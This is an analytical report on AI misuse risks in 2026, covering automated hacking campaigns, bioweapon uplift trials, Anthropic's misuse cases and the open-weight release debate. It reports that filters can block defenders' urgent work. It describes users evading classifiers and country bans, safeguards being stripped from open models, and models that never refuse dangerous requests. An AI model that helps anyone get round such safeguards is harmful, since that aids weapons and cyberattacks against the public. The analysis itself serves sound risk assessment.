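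*FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the FBI described a shift from human-operated hacking to largely automated attacks, in which agents rework failed requests and use newly discovered login details on their own. Humans still direct the tools, however, according to Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026).

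The FBI firmly attributes these campaigns to AI and has published evidence that defenders can use. Constantin (2026), in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*, reports that the bureau listed 102 internet addresses and the traces left by one framework, Artex, but gave no count of attacks and named no victims or culprits. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said only that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Skinner also recalls a wave of technology failures in the preceding weeks that affected Microsoft and several federal agencies. Officials attributed most of them to technical faults, so an outage that autumn should not be assumed to be an AI attack.

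Investigators can recognise these frameworks partly because they make so many attempts in quick succession that a company with good records can often spot them. This makes attributing individual attacks more reliable, but it also means that the known cases are the conspicuous ones. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may prioritise stealth. If they do, investigators could trace fewer attacks to AI while the real number rises, as can happen with complaints about cloned voices.

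### The PHP flaws

The best recent test of whether AI helps attackers or defenders more came in October 2026. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. They found and reported two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October.

News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before websites could install the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) had no reports of mass exploitation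 by then.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defenders can use the same tools as attackers to find flaws first. Without the AI audits, the flaws might have stayed in PHP until a criminal or a spy agency found them. The successful attacks on the decoys show that the danger was real, and the fact that no disaster was reported suggests that the response worked reasonably well.

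Five days is too short a time to prove that it worked, because an intruder who wants to steal data quietly may go unnoticed for months. The flaws may also have been harder to exploit on ordinary websites than on a machine set up to be attacked. And PHP had advantages that most software lacks. The whole industry was watching, the developers wrote the fixes quickly, and organisations such as the BBC had staff who could restrict a website at short notice.

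### Why finding flaws faster helps some people and hurts others

A fix protects only those who install it, and attackers learn from its release that a flaw exists. Users then need to install the fix before attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. In this invented example, working that out once took attackers 30 days, and with AI it takes two.

| Time a user takes to install the fix | Days at risk if attackers need 30 days | Days at risk if attackers need 2 days |
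|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0 | 1 |
| 20 days | 0 | 18 |
| 90 days | 60 | 88 |

The change hardly affects a company that installs fixes within three days. A company that takes 90 days was already at high risk, and that risk rises by about half. The change is largest for a company between these two, which used to install fixes quickly enough but is now at risk for 18 days after every serious fix.

The number of fixes also matters. Horne said that large technology companies were repairing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. Each repair makes the software permanently safer, and users who install repairs promptly benefit from all of them. But updates sometimes break other programs, so careful organisations test them first, and some machines cannot be taken offline for an afternoon.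 Users who cannot keep up are left with a growing number of published flaws that attackers know about.

If AI eventually finds most of the flaws in a program, defenders should have the advantage, because attackers will have fewer left to find. This could take years for old software, and new software keeps bringing new flaws. Equipment also doesn't benefit if its maker has gone out of business or stopped issuing updates.

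Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for now. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' problems are political. An attacker loses little when an attempt fails, but a company that lets an AI agent disconnect machines may shut down its own payroll, so managers have to agree on what the agent may do and who is responsible for its mistakes. Chismon considers autonomous defence too immature to rely on, though the NCSC's post *One does not simply defend agentically* also says that defenders can do much to prepare for it.

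The FBI nevertheless recommends automatic containment, along with human approval of payments. The two agencies disagree less than they appear to. Software that locks one suspicious account for an hour does little damage if it makes a mistake, so companies can automate that step long before they trust an agent with control of the whole network, which could do a great deal of damage.

The NCSC says good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it has seen. This is encouraging about the attacks of autumn 2026 and supports spending on resilience, because the remedies already exist. But some organisations lack the money or staff to use them.

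This reassurance may not apply to the next generation of attackers. Zero Energy followed many of the standard practices, and both Astra models took it over every time, although they had a head start and nobody tried to stop them. Good practice is enough against the tools the NCSC has seen criminals use. But to stop a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards, a company would probably also need people, or trustworthy software, to notice the intruder in the 15 hours before it finished.

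## Help towards biological weapons

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to help from an AI model, so there are no known cases to study, as there are with fraud and hacking. Most of the evidence comes from trials in which volunteers attempt harmless versions of the work, and some comes from a developer's records of what scientists asked its models to do. The trial results seem to conflict. Novices do much better on written questions with a model, but the largest trial in a real laboratory found no clear increase in the number who finished the work.

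### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker they are worried about, usually a novice, and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups attempt the same tasks and can use the internet, but only one can also use AI models. Graders who do not know who had a model score the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar in other ways, so a difference in scores too large to be chance is probably uplift from the model.

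Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a substitute task. Written questions are the easiest to mark, but experts have already phrased them in precise technical terms, whereas a novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem, work out what to ask, and recognise a bad answer. Written plans are closer to the real task. Experts can judge whether a plan looks feasible, but nobody tests whether it would work. In the laboratory, a contaminated dish can end an attempt even if the plan was good.

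The 2024 trials tested written work and found little evidence that AI models helped. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, OpenAI tested 100 people and found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. RAND, an American research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a model. Both trials used models that are now long out of date.

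### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The best evidence on hands-on laboratory work comes from Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Seventy-six had only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

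Participants worked alone, using a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training, four hours of instruction in using AI, and a goal for each task. Nobody gave them a protocol or told them which materials to use, and the stock list included irrelevant ones.

The main measure, which the team had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Models seemed more useful for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this comparison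 is less reliable because people choose whether to drop out. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked.

Models may still have affected the chance of finishing, because only nine people finished, and a real effect can go undetected with so few. If 55% of novices can grow the cells, 30% of those can assemble the DNA, and 40% of those can produce the virus, about 6.6% will finish, or five people in a group of 76. If a model raises the first figure to 69% and changes nothing else, 8.3% will finish, or about six people in a group of 77, which is only one more person.

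The trial's designers had expected many more people to finish, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the completion rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with models had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than that of the group without models.

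Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI moderately lowers the chance of success, to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. They designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

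The trial is strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not get 40% of novices through this work in eight weeks, but only weak evidence that they did not double a small chance of success. Such a doubling would matter a great deal if success meant a pandemic. Smaller trials provide even weaker evidence against an effect like this, yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes from a small, statistically non-significant comparison with Kimi K3 that neither model gives novices material help.

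The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker would have to set up a laboratory and get past any checks on DNA orders. But he could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help, which the trial did not allow.

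Such trials are slow, and AI companies release new models every few months. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that this trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Time is a bigger obstacle than money, since one leading set of written biology questions cost even more, an estimated $2.9 million.

### Written questions and the same generation of models

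In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) published a much more alarming result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The team had expert scores for four of the sets, and novices with models beat the experts on three of them.

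The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with models still got most of the problems wrong. That is an increase of about 3.4 times. The reported multiplier of 4.16 fits these percentages better if it is a ratio of odds, in which case "4.16 times more accurate" is an overstatement. The gain is large either way. The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

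The study also had few participants. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, switching between working with a model and without one. Ten people are too few to represent every sort of novice, even if they give many answers. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks.

Differences in the tasks probably explain much of why one trial found a large effect and the other did not. Zhang and colleagues gave people well-defined problems, whereas Active Site's participants had to work out for themselves what the problem was. Progress in AI does not explain the difference, because both trials used models of about the same age, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

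Uplift also depends on how well people use the models. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, which means that some people ignored good advice or failed to ask for it. At Active Site, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Uplift could therefore rise even without new models if novices learn to use AI better. In the computer trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in obtaining sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

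### Attack plans and "material" uplift

Developers promise to act if a model gives "material" or "significant" help with a weapon, but they can interpret those words in almost any way once they have the results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes criteria that a developer sets in advance. The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, tested an unreleased model with 527 non-experts. Those in biology had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject.

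Each person wrote a plan for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by an invented attacker with a limited budget. One group had only the internet, and another had the model from the start. A third group wrote their plans without the model and revised them with it the next day. Experts scored each stage of every plan without knowing who had used the model.

Under the criteria, uplift is material if an improvement on any measure is at least a tenth of the scale and is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The improvement must also appear both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise one. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its filters, and a repeat of the test found no material uplift.

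The biological plans did not pass, although experts rated 19% of those written with the model as at least as good as expert teaching. Both findings can be true because the 19% has no comparison group, so it measures how good the plans were, not how much the model helped. The more sceptical of two expert panels gave model-assisted biological plans an average 7% chance of delivering a weapon and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

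Fixing the criteria in advance is an improvement, because it stops a company from redefining "material" when it dislikes the result. But these criteria are easy for a model to pass. A model that greatly helped people to write plans from scratch, but did not improve existing ones, would be judged to provide no material uplift. With about 45 people in each group and a correction for dozens of comparisons, the study could also miss a moderate effect. A developer deciding whether a release is safe should worry more about missing an effect than about a false alarm.

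The UK AI Security Institute found large uplift in writing a virus-recovery protocol. It studied only that one laboratory procedure, whereas Gupta and colleagues asked for everything from buying supplies to avoiding the police.

### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

People disagree about why Active Site's participants failed. One explanation is that they lacked tacit knowledge, which is skill that is learned by practice and hard to write down, such as recognizing healthy cells or keeping a sample sterile. If this is the obstacle, better text will not remove it. Hong and colleagues found some support for this view. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with models lost some confidence in them, while people without models became more convinced that AI would have helped.

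The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. In November 2026, researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests AI models, published a study of the participants' notebooks and conversations. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) concentrated on the DNA task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right components from a list and a suitable method for joining them. A model should be most useful for desk work like this.

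The new count goes by what each person used in their last attempt. Active Site's original figures went by what people requested, and 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials had requested the correct ones. That overstated how many succeeded, because many had requested right and wrong components together and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the DNA task | People with models who got this far | Share of the previous stage |
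|---|---|---|
| Entered the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right components | 33 | 55% |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 88% |
| Succeeded | 12 | 41% |

Under the old count, 12 of 56 people (21%) succeeded in the lab, but under the new count the rate could be as high as 41%. More than half of the people who requested materials had made a mistake on paper that manual skill could not have corrected.

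If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been more careful in their lab work. The count also includes only people with models, so it cannot show whether the internet group chose any better.

Rodriguez and colleagues then compared models from 2025 and 2026. The newer ones no longer made several of the serious mistakes, and they coped better with the badly worded questions that novices tend to ask. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift. But the comparison tested only the models' advice. Seventeen of the 29 people who had the right components and method still failed, and only another laboratory trial could show how many of them would have succeeded with a better model.

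Some of SecureBio's scientists go further and argue that people overrate tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) object to using one term for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a new kind of failure. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs weeks to months to learn to follow a whole protocol reliably, and years to learn to diagnose new kinds of failure. They cite the 7,500 students, many of them young, who enter an international engineering biology competition each year as a sign that the basic skills are common.

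Active Site's results support part of this argument. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells in eight weeks, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge. But only about 6% of participants finished the core sequence, even though they didn't have to equip the laboratory themselves. The ability to combine basic skills in one project may therefore remain rare even if the skills themselves are common.

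The main question is which skills an attack requires. Jia and colleagues say the simplest route to harm needs only basic ones. If they are right, inexperience protects society less than many people assume. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, because a public account of the simplest route would itself be dangerous. Students who learn with teachers and tested protocols are also weak evidence of what a person could do alone and in secret.

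If basic laboratory skills are easy to learn, some novices could already do much of the work without AI, so the danger before language models existed was higher than people thought. These novices would then be held back mostly by a lack of knowledge and judgement. A 2025 model that gave wrong advice would not have changed that, but a later model could by giving good advice. If manual skill is the main barrier instead, AI's contribution will grow more slowly, at least until models can watch someone work and correct them.

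### Newer models and better-trained users

A model can improve considerably before a trial shows any increase in success. Anthropic ran two biological uplift trials for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Section 2*, a summary of that card, participants in one trial who planned a virology protocol with the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, but nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, which used a catastrophic scenario, experts judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model's help and likely to succeed.

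Suppose that one critical failure ruins a protocol and that failures occur at random. With an average of 6.6 failures per protocol, about 1 protocol in 740 would contain none. With an average of 4.3, about 1 in 74 would. The success rate would be ten times higher, but a trial with a few dozen people would probably record no successes at either average. If the average fell to one, more than a third of protocols would work. Real mistakes are less random than this, but the example shows why counting failures can give an earlier warning than counting successes.

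Many written test questions also no longer reveal much about what new models can do, according to *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real danger. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) calls OpenAI's latest model highly capable in biology but describes mixed changes from earlier models "rather than a distinct step change".

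*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training could benefit more from AI models than novices, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. It cites CRISPR-GPT, a system that junior researchers have used to carry out successful gene-editing experiments. If so, finding that a model gives novices little help is weak evidence about what a trained biologist could do with it.

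Anthropic has become more worried about such users. In June 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help people make known weapons but did not meet its threshold for helping them make new ones. It called the second judgement much less clear than for previous models, and said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

### Five cases from Anthropic's records

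Trials show what people can do with a model, but not whether anyone with dangerous aims is trying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic believes it is the first company to publish such evidence. It withheld the names of the scientists, institutions and countries.

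- **Chikungunya.** A user wanted help with a grant application for research on making this mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The work was to take place at a military institute. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests. They came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, whose developer later programmed it to send sensitive questions to more permissive models.
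- **Bird flu.** A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how the virus adapts to mammals. Classifiers confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company thinks they provided mainly clerical help with analysis and planning.
- **The smallpox family.** A customer of an account reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. It concerned how these viruses evade immune defences. The classifier allowed it, partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
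- **Venoms.** A researcher compiled an atlas of animal toxins and built software to optimise them. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other drugs, but some of the toxins cause paralysis.
- **Toxin redesign.** A researcher on a national programme redesigned toxins by computer, and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic banned the accounts but wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", so none of the five is a proven case of misuse. Anthropic did establish that the users got around its controls, including its ban on customers in certain countries. After the company shut down the chikungunya platform's accounts in May, the operator returned within days.

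The cases are also weak evidence about uplift, because these people were already scientists and nobody knows how far they would have got without Claude. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves a lot of work, but most of the work of making a weapon comes after the funding. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such research is. When the company examined 30 days of activity linked to what it considers adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

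Experts disagree about how to interpret the secrecy. In an interview for *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz said that hidden identities can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists might also hide their identities to use the best available tools. Military involvement is ambiguous too, because the US military funds research on infectious diseases to protect its own troops. Koblentz considered it a leap to treat the cases as evidence of a secret programme.

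In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the report before publication, as calling the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Weber may have good reasons to suspect the governments involved, but Anthropic's published evidence does not establish that the users were state-sponsored weapons developers. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

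Even a user's honest account of their aims might not show whether their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic notes that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could ask a model for help with good intentions. Koblentz would want to examine the researcher's publications, funding and other evidence about the country's weapons work. Little of that appears in a conversation with a chatbot, and outside experts cannot look it up without the names.

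## What releasing a model's weights adds to the risk

Anthropic could identify its five biology cases and close the scientists' accounts because their requests passed through its service. The developer of an open-weight model can't see requests or cut off access once other people have copies. Critics of open release think this makes publishing a highly capable model reckless. Supporters think the benefits are large, and that release adds little danger because people can already get similar abilities elsewhere.

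### The case for release

A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. It pays only for the computing, can adapt the model to its work, and need not worry that a supplier will change or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, lists these as real benefits, although it is about the models' danger. AISI also needs open weights for some of its own safety research. Casper and colleagues note that the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a system close to the frontier.

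Supporters also want to stop a few firms from controlling AI. Reflection, which released its first open-weight model in November 2026, argues in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that open weights spread the benefits of AI widely. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, adds that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect and use them where the internet is unreliable.

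Reflection and Z.AI have a commercial interest in this argument, but some of the evidence comes from elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to help fight them off. Analysing an attack can look much like preparing one, so a closed model's filters may block a defender's urgent work.

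### The case against release

Critics' main objection is that release is permanent. Nobody can recall the copies, monitor their use or stop their owners from removing the safeguards. For models with dangerous abilities, AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

Removing a model's safeguards takes some skill, but once one skilled team has done it and published the altered version, anyone can download it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. The finding about image models is the best evidence that open weights have contributed to serious harm.

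Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit.

Supporters of releasing weights can reply that closed models can be misused too. Attackers buy illegally resold access to them, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that customers who retrain a closed model through its developer's service can override its safeguards. But the developer can cut off these routes when it finds them.

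The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so Z.AI and Concordia AI expect the risk from them to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But people without that hardware can rent the models cheaply from hosting companies, which can watch for abuse and ban customers. Nobody can supervise a model running on a home computer, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year.

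### How far open-weight models lag in hacking

AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models that looked strongest at hacking when they came out. It compared their results with those of older closed models and estimated that they lagged closed models by four to seven months. Its internal tests through most of 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and website security. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and 8 an expert with more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

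The lag was longer on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated company. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the best closed models at hacking, so V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on this test. The headline range therefore fits the best open-weight model better than it fits the runner-up.

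AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than tasks. A stalled attack is also hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to follow a long plan.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. The table compares each with the closed model it matched on the short tasks. A full network run uses 100 million tokens, whether or not the attack succeeds. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

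| Models compared | Cost per task, open | Cost per task, closed | Full network run, open | Full network run, closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | $6.12 | $15.17 | $46 | $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 | $0.28 | $12.50 | $1.19 | $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, so the $0.28 figure applies to tasks that were easy for V4-Pro. The costs are also based on the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies.

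How much a low price helps an attacker depends on the attack. For $85, an attacker could run V4-Pro against a company's network about 70 times, but every run might stall at much the same step. In bulk attacks that use simple, known methods, if V4-Pro can do the job reliably at a forty-fifth of the cost, an attacker can reach 45 times as many targets for the same money. The attacks that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 were of this kind.

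AISI notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The results apply only to hacking, and AISI could not tell from them whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

Within days, tests of a new model partly answered the question about the April jump. The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the end of the month. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it more capable at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models.

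| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Score on ExploitBench | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that could run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. In the worst outcome, the attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that outcome, while the leading American models reached it for about half the flaws.

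Kimi K3 also completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards, as AISI did for Zero Energy.

Moonshot launched the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than earlier ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) adds that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model never refused a request.

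So open-weight models' lag behind the frontier stayed roughly the same, while the capability that anyone could download rose sharply. A constant lag doesn't protect victims if the frontier is moving quickly, because the danger to them depends on how capable the attacker's model is, whether or not a better one exists.

### Why the estimates differ

Other estimates of the lag range from about three to seven months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used general benchmarks and found a much shorter lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

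| Source | Date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4–5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
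| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General benchmarks, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |

The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at general work because of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A US official has accused Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, of distilling one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the outputs would have contained little about hacking. If this is right, filters on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous abilities to open ones. This explanation is still a guess, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such gap in Moonshot's training didn't last long.

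Even a single test can give two estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 that Opus 4.6 had managed, which implies a lag of five months. But the first closed model to complete the attack did so in April, only three months before Kimi K3. The five-month estimate is more useful for judging typical performance, but an analyst worried about what a persistent attacker might achieve has reason to use the shorter one.

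Kimi K3.1 Pro launched about four months after Mythos 5, and its weights became available to download about five months after Mythos 5. The download date is the relevant one for misuse without supervision. All these figures also leave out closed models that companies have built but not released, so the true gap between the best open and the best closed models is longer.

### What a few months are worth

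AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model that lacks the same safeguards.

Both sides accept that the lag is a matter of months. Supporters of restriction think that delay is valuable enough to preserve, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too short to rely on. The choice between these views depends on how much defenders get done during the lag and how much longer it would last if a particular developer withheld its weights.

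A browser maker can find and repair many flaws in five months, but a hospital that needs years to replace its old software gains little whether the lag is four months or ten. The lag also helps only those organisations that can use the best closed models or that benefit from someone else's repairs.

Security fixes can also reveal flaws before users can install them. Firefox's code is public, so attackers can often read a fix before the update comes out. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A closed model might do the same, but its developer could try to block the request. Defenders who use the preparation time to publish hundreds of fixes therefore also need to shorten the wait between publishing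 a fix and releasing the update.

The large number of serious flaws that researchers disclosed in October 2026 led Lambert, a prominent writer on open models, to reconsider their cyber risks in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert guessed that more people and resources were going into repairs, and wrote that the reported strain on emergency security teams "seems like the system working". It may be, but overworked teams are also a sign that defenders have little spare capacity to handle a faster pace of disclosures.

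How long a developer can delay attackers by withholding a model's weights depends on its rivals. If the best open-weight model is two months ahead of the next, withholding it delays attackers by at most two months. Withholding the second-best doesn't delay them, because they can use the best. On Raschka's figures, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a rule that applied only to Amazon would not have changed the lag. This weakens the case for restraint by one company or country and strengthens the case for agreements that include every leading developer of open-weight models.

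### The Beam release

Reflection used marginal-risk reasoning to decide whether to publish Beam. It rated the model "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, hacking and loss of control. For weapons and hacking, "Limited" means a release does not materially change the threat compared with similar open-weight models already available.

For biology, the *Beam Model Technical Report* includes a small trial with 20 people, none of whom had a scientific education or had studied beyond undergraduate level. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, without knowing which one they had. They had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists have already reconstructed. An expert marked the plans against 14 criteria, and nobody did any laboratory work.

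The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total. Without that person, the group's average would have been about 1.1.

Reflection acknowledges that the difference is not statistically significant. The trial also had no group without a model, so it could compare the two models but not measure uplift from either. With ten people in each group, even that comparison is very uncertain. If a quarter of all novices could write a good plan with Beam, a group of ten would still include none of them about 6% of the time.

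Averages are a poor guide here because a single capable attacker could be enough. The score of 56 from someone without scientific training therefore deserves more attention than the eight zeros. The sensible next step would be to find out whether that person already knew something relevant, used the model unusually well or was lucky.

Refusals may also explain part of Beam's low score. On a separate test of high-risk biology requests, Beam refused 64.6%, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. If Beam withheld answers it could have given, people who remove its safeguards might get more from it than the ten participants did, so the trial is weak evidence about what Beam could do for an attacker without those safeguards.

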